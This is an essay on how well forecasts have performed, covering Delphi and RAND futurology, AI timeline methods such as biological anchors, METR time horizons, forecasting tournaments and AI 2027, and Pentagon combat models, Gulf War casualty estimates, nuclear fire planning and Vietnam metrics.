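Forecasts of technology decades ahead were harder to check, and RAND's researchers had disagreed from the start about whether to attempt such work. Hounshell describes a meeting in December 1946 at which the statistician Samuel Wilks wanted to stay close to hard data on weapons and their effects, because he thought results would become less reliable as analysts moved away from that data. Olaf Helmer, a RAND mathematician, wanted to develop methods for making decisions under uncertainty. The group ended up closer to Helmer's position.

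Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey later developed the Delphi method for combining expert opinions. The organiser sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and do not know who said what. The organiser then sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the more extreme ones, and invites them to revise their own. After several rounds, the middle answer becomes the group's forecast. Anonymity is meant to stop the most senior or forceful person from dominating.

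In an early trial, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest of the first answers was about a hundred times the lowest, but the highest of the final answers was about twice the lowest. The experts may have learned from one another's reasons, or they may have moved towards the middle because they found out that they disagreed with everyone else. Nobody could tell which from the trial, because nobody knew the right answer.

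Helmer and Theodore Gordon used Delphi in 1964 to ask panels of experts when various inventions would arrive. The experts expected controlled nuclear fusion to produce power by the 1980s, which was much too early. The method could reduce the influence of one overconfident expert, but it could not correct optimism that most of the experts shared.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, who had left RAND, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Some were good predictions, such as the widespread use of computers in business and personal pagers that might become pocket telephones. Others did not come true, such as programmed dreams, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and human hibernation for months or years.

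Many items are hard to score because Kahn and Wiener did not say how common, cheap or effective an invention had to be, the same difficulty Marshall and Meckling described. When Richard Albright later had a group of experts judge the list, the forecasts about computers and communications did much better than those in other fields. Albright attributed this to computing's decades of falling costs and rising power. Forecasters could extend that trend without knowing which machines would result, but they had no similar trend to extend for human hibernation, another item on the list.

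## Forecasting AI progress

Kahn and Wiener's best predictions extended a trend in computing. Most AI forecasts also extend trends, some in computing power and others in the measured abilities of AI models. Organisers of tournaments and surveys instead ask people for their judgement. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to score for accuracy.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how to build such a system. She therefore asked when a developer could afford the compute to train one, and used the human brain as a guide to how much that would be. The calculation had four steps:

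1. Estimate how much computing the brain does, roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and assume that a transformative model needs about ten times as much to run.
2. Estimate the training compute from several biological "anchors". One starts from the computing a brain does in its first thirty years, about 10²⁴ operations. Another starts from all the computing that animals' nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹. Most of the others combine the size of the model with evidence on how much data neural networks need.
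3. Project how much compute developers can afford each year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, and how far better training methods reduce the requirement.
4. For each year, work out the probability that developers can afford what the model requires.

According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra gave the anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and left 10 per cent for the possibility that all of them were much too low. *Ajeya Cotra*, a page on a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the resulting forecast as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. When she released the report, Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her estimates were "very much in flux". Two years later she moved her median to 2040.

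An invented example shows how much the date depends on the third step. Suppose the compute requirement starts at a million times what developers can afford, a gap of about twenty doublings. Suppose also, roughly as Cotra assumed, that chip prices halve every two and a half years, budgets double every two years, and better methods halve the requirement every three years. Together these trends close the gap by 1.23 doublings a year, so it disappears in about sixteen years. But researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. Using that rate for better methods cuts the wait to about eight years.

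The choice of anchors is weaker still. The anchors differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁷, so the forecast date depends heavily on how they are weighted, and no experiment can show whether the brain is a good guide to what training requires. The wiki page quotes a complaint that although the model is explicit, people make every decision about how to build and use it by intuition.

### Time horizons

METR's forecasting method needs no assumption about the brain, because it starts from what models can already do. Its measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

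1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. For some tasks METR has to rely on an expert's estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task, usually six times, and a program scores most of the results.
3. Researchers fit a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths.
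4. The length at which the curve passes through 50 per cent is the agent's time horizon.
5. To forecast, they plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and extend the trend.

The curve in the third step can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

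METR's first paper, in March 2025, gave the best model a horizon of about an hour and found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. METR needed new tasks because its old ones could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

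A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the recent pace, models would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would need about eighteen months.

The starting point is also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. If the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow for their profession, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The table applies an error of that size to the 27-hour figure.

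| True horizon in November 2026 | Months to reach 167 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 14 | 27 |
| 27 hours | 9 | 18 |
| 62 hours | 5 | 10 |

The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the reanalysis. That makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but does not change the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their fast completion times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

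Extending the trend also assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks of about two to thirty minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI than shorter ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed this easy range by early 2025, so it distorts the history of the trend more than it distorts a forecast that starts from 27 hours.

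Individual forecasts based on the trend have done reasonably well. In January 2026 Cotra, who by then worked at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Seven weeks later METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak evidence for changing her mind that much. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR measured it on different tasks.

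### What a 50 per cent horizon leaves out

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who doesn't know which group a task belongs to has to check the work.

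Many jobs also need a much higher success rate. GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes. Putting both figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.8, and the resulting curve reaches 99 per cent success for tasks of about half a minute. METR does not report 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

The tasks are also cleaner than most work. Each has full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the problem, like a freelance contractor, and an employee who knows the project would often be quicker. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic test. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other fields, including driving and operating a computer through its screen.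 It found similar trends across fields but different time horizons, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how well its agents handle its employees' research work. Their success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference.

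Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the popular forecasts are badly misleading. He calculates that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style estimates for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also extrapolates a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's.

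Naam is right that a horizon measured on clean tasks is a poor guide to how much an employer can delegate. But the 80 per cent success threshold probably exaggerates the gap, because some real tasks are impossible or badly specified. If nobody could complete 15 per cent of the tasks, a model would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, and could never exceed 85 per cent. At 50 per cent success, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of roughly two or three hours, so the gap to METR's figures for the best public models is nearer tenfold than a hundredfold. Naam's better point is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, although four months is a short period for judging a trend.

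Models also do worse on tests of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

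### Tournaments and surveys

Forecasters can use judgement to account for factors that trends don't capture. In a forecasting tournament, the organiser writes questions with exact rules for deciding the answer, participants give probabilities, and the organiser combines them, often by taking the median. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule rewards participants who gave it a high probability. Combining forecasts relies on participants' errors partly cancelling out, so it works badly when most of them share a mistaken view.

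Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned such forecasts in 2021 for four benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model then scored 7 per cent, and the forecasters predicted about 13 per cent by June 2022 and 52 per cent by 2025. A Google model scored 50 per cent in the first year, although Steinhardt had thought the 2025 forecast surprisingly bold. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, the forecasters expected a rise from 44 to 57 per cent, and the result was 68. Progress on video recognition was also faster than they expected. Progress was slower than forecast only on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

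The following year's results were less one-sided. In *AI forecasting*, Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts of AI performance on MATH and MMLU up to June 2023 and concluded that AI experts had done fairly well. A year earlier, he had thought experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear war, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on earlier questions. The table, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the average probability that each group assigned to the results that AI models later achieved. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages.

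| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9% | 21% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. An event given a 2.3 per cent chance can happen without anyone having reasoned badly, but the superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four results. These are not four independent mistakes, because one underestimate of how quickly language models would improve could have produced them all. The superforecasters' general skill was not in doubt, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions,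 from several fields, that had resolved by mid-2025.

Survey forecasts of more distant events are much less stable. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous year's survey. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

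A recent result in mathematics shows that many experts can also share a mistaken expectation. The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers, takes about n³ operations. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. As Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), the proof includes a matching lower bound, so no method can reach a smaller exponent. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The researchers were right that better methods existed, but they had no proof that improvement would continue to 2. Polling more of them would probably not have helped, because they were all relying on the same record of progress.

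### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, combined trends with judgement. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario contains many predictions specific enough to score, and the project also published the model behind the dates.

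A physicist who blogs as titotal examined that model in June 2025. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next take 3.6 months, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen seconds. Titotal objected that this assumption largely determined the forecast date and had little support in the data on existing AI models, and also pointed out that a graph its developers had circulated did not match the forecasting model's output.

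The forecasters acknowledged the error in the graph and revised their model, but defended growth faster than an exponential. They argued that an AI that could do everything a skilled person can would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would in effect be infinite, and an exponential never reaches infinity. This is a good argument that the measure must break down at some point, but it doesn't show that the change will come soon or that 10 per cent is the right figure. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had themselves written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They did not know which horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

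The faulty graph also misled readers who tried to check the forecast. In *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion on LessWrong, one reader compared GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes with the graph's line, which reached four hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had shared, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model itself.

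Their grading covered many other predictions, including these:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The forecasters judged that, overall, measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to 75 per cent. Forecasters who grade themselves can be generous, and an outsider might dispute the verdict that "most qualitative predictions are on pace". But they published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, so anyone can redo the calculation.

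The forecasters have also kept revising their dates. The table uses two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a higher standard, an AI that the company would rather keep than its human researchers.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (the scenario) | Automated coding | Early 2027 |
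| February 2026 | Automated coding | Kokotajlo 2029, Lifland early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, according to all the authors |

The April change rested partly on data and partly on impression. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added new models and shortened its estimates of the current doubling time. But Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that cut alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

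In November a METR report on faster progress at Anthropic prompted a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it that AI was already making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. Their model, less than three months old, had put the chance of this below 4 per cent even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group. They reported this discrepancy prominently and listed possible explanations, but could not tell which was right.

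### Too slow on ability, too fast on use

Many of these forecasts were too pessimistic, whereas the weapons estimates that Marshall and Meckling studied were too optimistic. Contractors promised too much because they wanted orders, and forecasters in a tournament have no such incentive. This explains why forecasters might avoid the contractors' optimism, but not why they were too pessimistic.

One reason forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks is probably that a benchmark is an easier kind of target than a weapon. A missile is late if its engine, guidance or warhead is late, whereas a benchmark is beaten as soon as any method works. A forecaster who can see why each known approach will fail may still be proved wrong by one that nobody has tried. Developers also spent far more on training than they had before, and forecasters who extrapolated from past scores were in effect assuming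 the old rate of investment.

Putting AI to use is more like building a missile. The model has to be reliable, the software around it has to work, and customers, employees and often regulators have to accept it. Forecasts of when this will happen have often been too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla cars would be able to work as driverless taxis in 2020, but no Tesla worked as one that year.

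In early 2025, METR tested forecasts of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and economists and AI experts expected nearly 40 per cent. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the result is weak evidence about programmers today, but it shows that experts could be badly wrong about the usefulness of tools that were already available.

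Revenue is an important exception. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that participants in a survey of forecasts for 2025 underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Customers evidently bought AI faster than forecasters expected, even where it was slow to replace workers.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. The same survey's participants expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81. Greenblatt thought it plausible that horizons would reach eight hours by August 2025, more than three times GPT-5's horizon. As with Soviet missiles, adjusting every forecast in the same direction would have worked only for a while. Someone who saw the MATH results and began to expect faster progress than the forecasters did would have made a larger error than they did on SWE-bench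 in 2025, but a smaller one than the AI Futures Project's model in 2026.

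## Models that could not be tested

Pentagon analysts calculated the outcome of a war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, but they could never check their results because the war never happened. By 1980 the Defense Department was spending about $250 million a year on quantitative studies, many of which used computer models of combat to help decide what forces to buy. People who forecast an AI model's test score, by contrast, can usually check their forecast within a year or two.

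### How a combat model works

Many of these models built on equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester introduced in 1914. He supposed that each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number of enemies firing at it. If a blue force of B tanks fights a red force of R tanks, and each blue tank destroys enemies at a rate b and each red tank at a rate r, then:

dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

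Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the square law:

R₀² − R² = E × (B₀² − B²)

Here R₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers, and E is b/r, the effectiveness of a blue tank relative to a red one. Numbers matter more than quality because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets.

*Models, Data, And War* (1980), a critique by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives the example of 20 NATO tanks fighting 60 Warsaw Pact tanks to the death. If the tanks are equally effective, Lanchester's square law leaves √(60² − 20²), or about 57, Pact tanks. NATO's tanks would have to be nine times as effective to fight to a draw. Lanchester also proposed a linear law for gunners who fire into an area without seeing what they hit. Under that law, 40 Pact tanks survive, and NATO's tanks need to be only three times as effective for a draw.

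Which tank an army should buy can depend on which law a model uses. Suppose the army can afford either 20 ordinary tanks or 10 advanced ones that are each three times as effective. The advanced force is stronger under the linear law, by 30 (3 × 10) to 20, but the ordinary force is stronger under the square law, by 400 (20²) to 300 (3 × 10²). GAO found two Pentagon models that used different laws for missiles firing at attack aircraft, and could not say which was right.

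Evidence from past battles did not settle the matter either. In 1954 a researcher named Engel showed that Lanchester's equations closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, but many studies of other battles contradicted his result. The equations describe identical weapons on open ground, while real armies mix infantry, artillery and aircraft and can hide behind hills.

### Where the inputs came from

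Some models combined all of a division's weapons into a single firepower score, so somebody had to decide how many rifles were worth one tank. One model, IDAGAM, took its casualty rates partly from 37 past engagements. Fifteen of these were on Okinawa and only two in France, although the Pentagon wanted the model for a war in Europe.

Another model, CEM, depended heavily on a number called the k-factor. Analysts calculated the value that would make CEM reproduce the result of a war game, a field experiment or a more detailed model. Any judgements in the war game then entered CEM as if they were data. Small changes in the k-factor could drastically alter the policy conclusion, but nobody had documented the values or the scenarios behind them.

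Errors in such inputs compound. In *What Good Are Warfare Models?*, Anger (1981) considered a model that multiplies five probabilities, such as the chances of detecting, hitting and killing an opponent. If each is 25 per cent too high, the result is too high by a factor of about three (1.25⁵). Anger, who worked at the Center for Naval Analyses, thought an analyst would be lucky to keep the errors that small. He wanted analysts to use models only for a "crude sorting" of alternatives and to ignore differences smaller than a factor of three.

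Even plain mistakes could last for years. In a 1969 model and another based on it, air support for ground troops had no effect on the outcome of the battle because it cancelled out in the mathematics, and analysts did not notice until 1973.

The Pentagon replied that senior officials relied on studies rather than models, and that study directors judged how far to trust a model's results. GAO accepted the distinction but pointed to a study of how many tanks the country should hold in reserve. One analyst had run the whole study on a model documented only in personal notes. The officials who received the study could hardly have known which of its assumptions to question.

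Little had improved a decade later. Davis and Blumenthal complained in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), a paper for the Defense Department, that detailed models often predicted attrition far above anything in history. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster. When policymakers asked in 1989 how far NATO could cut its forces before they became too thin to cover the front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 divisions to 45, and at first the analysts did not mention that they disagreed. Davis and Blumenthal proposed a new Pentagon office to sponsor historical research, experiments and comparisons between models. They did not want it to certify models centrally, because whether a model is good enough depends on the study it is used for.

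### The Gulf War

Analysts soon used the models to forecast a real war. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition prepared to drive it out. The table lists the main forecasts of American losses, as collected in The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016).

| Forecast | Killed and wounded | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs and National Security Council, as reported in September 1990 | 20,000–30,000 | not given |
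| Barry Posen, political scientist, November | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Military medical planners, December | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution, December | 3,000–16,000 | 1,049–4,136 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist, January 1991 | not given | under 1,000 |

The ground war lasted four days. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Doomsday for War Forecasts* (1991) put the number of Americans killed in those four days at 79, and later counts for the whole war came to about 150. The medical planners' figure was nearly fifty times that later total, and Epstein's lowest estimate was seven times it.

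The earliest military estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. The government sent a second army corps and approved an attack around the Iraqi flank partly because it was worried about casualties, so a bad forecast may have contributed to a better plan. But the military's estimates barely fell after the plan changed. In mid-February, after four weeks of bombing, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days of fighting.

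Epstein defended his combat model by saying, "If the war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply." He meant that the Iraqis had not resisted. That reasonably explains why his forecast failed, but it is a poor defence because one of the main things an official needed to know was whether Iraqi soldiers would fight. Mearsheimer, who used no mathematical model, made the closest forecast because he judged the Iraqi army to be much worse than its opponent, though he too failed to foresee the long air campaign.

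Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* argues that the scholars' forecasts were still useful, because nearly all of them correctly predicted a short, decisive war with far fewer American casualties than in Korea or Vietnam. That seems right for a president deciding whether to fight, but the casualty numbers were much less useful for deciding how many hospital beds to send.

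### Counting blast and leaving out fire

Models also go wrong by omitting what analysts find hard to calculate. American planners based their estimates of nuclear damage almost entirely on blast, although the heat of a large explosion can start fires over a wider area. The historian Lynn Eden traced this omission in her book *Whole World on Fire*. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarises her argument and adds declassified documents.

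Eden estimates that a 300-kiloton bomb exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon would start a mass fire that, within tens of minutes, would cover 40 to 65 square miles, considerably more than the area blast would wreck. She says that, as a very conservative general estimate, fire doubles the damage. A book passage quoted in *Fire excluded from U.S. nuclear death estimates* puts the radius of a firestorm at two to five times that of blast, which would make the area four to 25 times as large. The effect of omitting fire is therefore very uncertain, but it could easily have mattered more than the refinements planners were making to their blast estimates.

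Air Force analysts began by studying blast damage during the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. By the early 1950s they had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different structures fairly accurately. Most of their experts were civil engineers, and they had no comparable experts on fire. Nuclear tests then widened the gap between what they knew about blast and what they knew about fire. Before one test in 1953, officials made a house highly fire-resistant so that fire would not interfere with measuring the effect of blast on it.

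In 1960 the Navy's Admiral Burke and George Kistiakowsky, by then Eisenhower's science adviser, complained that the first unified nuclear war plan counted only blast damage and therefore called for too many weapons. The planning staff answered in 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur". In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainty about weather and civil defence. Brode's group developed a method for predicting it, but in the early 1990s the planning staff's deputy head, an admiral, said that "fire is gravy" and cancelled the work.

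Zimmerman, a physicist who reviewed Eden's book, attributed the omission to ordinary bureaucratic inertia. He pointed out that no reliable method for calculating mass fires existed until the 1980s, and that blast destroyed a larger area of Hiroshima than fire did. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that the surveys of Hiroshima and Nagasaki agreed with modern predictions of fire damage, and that putting as much effort into fire as into blast might have changed the early war plans. Eden (2005), in a letter of the same title, denied Zimmerman's charge that she had alleged a conspiracy. She blamed the omission on how the organisation had learned to define its problem.

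The dispute over predicting fires is not entirely settled. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, found no basis for estimating the probability of mass fires, and the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) still lists fires among collapsed buildings as a key uncertainty. But leaving fire out assumes it has no effect, which is less plausible than almost any figure in the dispute.

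Whether it was reasonable to leave out fire depends on the question. A planner who needs to be sure of destroying a target can count blast alone and treat fire as a bonus, a form of a fortiori analysis. But the same figures are misleading for deciding how many weapons are enough or estimating how many civilians will die, and McNamara used them for both in his table for assured destruction.

### Vietnam's indicators

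In Vietnam, American officials had a real war to measure, but they still had trouble measuring the right things. Moïse gives a small example in *The War in Numbers*. In 1964, American advisers began judging South Vietnam's coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched. The patrols then moved to crowded waters, where they could search many boats quickly, and away from places where they were more likely to find enemy supplies.

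The main American strategy was to wear the enemy down. If communist forces lost people faster than they could replace them, they would shrink and eventually give up. To track progress, the military command needed to know the enemy's losses and strength.

The US military estimated enemy losses in Vietnam mostly by counting bodies. Officers who reported low counts hurt their chances of promotion, and many counted dead civilians or invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the coalition in the Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him to make up a number. But the historian Edwin Moïse thinks total enemy losses were probably not overstated, because so many soldiers died of disease or in bombing where nobody could count them. The total may have been about right only because these errors offset each other, in which case the counts would still have been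 useless for comparing units or operations.

The figures for enemy strength were worse. The command's estimate of guerrillas and militia stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967. In 1967 the lowest figures intelligence analysts could defend implied a total enemy strength well over 400,000, while the command had been telling reporters 297,000. Senior officers feared the reaction to a higher number, so they dropped the militias and political workers from the count, and the October total fell to 235,852. On the day the communists launched the Tet Offensive in January 1968, official records showed 55,744 North Vietnamese regular soldiers in the South. By July the command had raised its January estimate to 93,501.

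The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was supposed to measure control of the countryside in South Vietnam. Each month American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate category for those under communist control. A computer used the grades to calculate the share of the population living in secure areas. The advisers were often grading their own work, and few could visit every hamlet. At the end of 1967 the system put about two-thirds of the population in relatively secure areas, just before the Tet Offensive reached most of the country's cities.

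Some officials knew the loss figures were too high but thought they could still use the trend. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records the argument that the overstatement was "reasonably consistent". Consistency would deal with the errors in counting, but not with the enemy's control over its own losses. Alain Enthoven's systems analysis office studied engagements from 1966 and found that the enemy had chosen the time and place of most of them. Communist commanders could therefore keep their losses at a level they could replace by fighting less often.

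This undermined the case for sending more troops, which assumed, much as Lanchester's equations do, that more American soldiers would inflict proportionately more losses. In May 1967 Enthoven told McNamara that, even on optimistic assumptions, another 200,000 Americans would take ten years to wear the enemy out. He needed no elaborate model, and his analysis was more useful than most of the statistics because he asked who controlled the number everybody was watching.

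### What a bad model is good for

James Hodges, a statistician at RAND, asked what analysts can properly do with models like these. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it, if part of it is grossly implausible, or if nobody has the data to test it. He allows six uses:

- organising data, or giving people a reason to collect better data;
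- running part of an automatic system, such as one that schedules repairs, where managers can judge the results directly;
- making an a fortiori argument;
- prompting ideas, which somebody then has to check by other means;
- illustrating an idea in order to sell it, as an architect's scale model does;
- training people, even with deliberately unrealistic features.

Only the a fortiori use can support a conclusion about an untested policy, and it works only if the analyst knows which way the model is wrong. One of Hodges's colleagues used a combat simulation called JANUS to assess exotic new weapons. The weapons always worked as advertised in JANUS, so they would do worse in real combat. An analyst could therefore reject a weapon that did badly in the simulation, but could not recommend one that did well.

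Using a model to prompt ideas is riskier, because the model produces numbers and people are tempted to believe them. Hodges suggested, half seriously, that his 15-year-old nephew could fill in blank charts with made-up figures, and a research team could then look for plausible explanations. Any idea this produced would need the same independent evidence as one from an untested combat model, but would cost much less to generate. The comparison is a little unfair to models that contain some real data, but it is a good test of whether the data contribute anything.

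### Models of AI speeding up AI research

Some of the most important models in AI policy are also bad in Hodges's sense. They describe a feedback loop in which AI does part of the research that improves AI. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, published in 2023 by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. The central estimate is about three years. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, which combines a similar account of automation with a model of economic growth. In GATE, the economy produces more as AI takes over more tasks, and investors put some of the extra output into chips and research.

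Both models use real data on computing costs, spending and past improvements in algorithms, but no data covers several of their most important inputs. Nobody has automated every cognitive task, so nobody has observed how much compute that takes. Nor does anyone know how much the tasks AI still can't do would hold back the rest. The records of how hard it is to keep improving algorithms come almost entirely from research by people rather than by AI.

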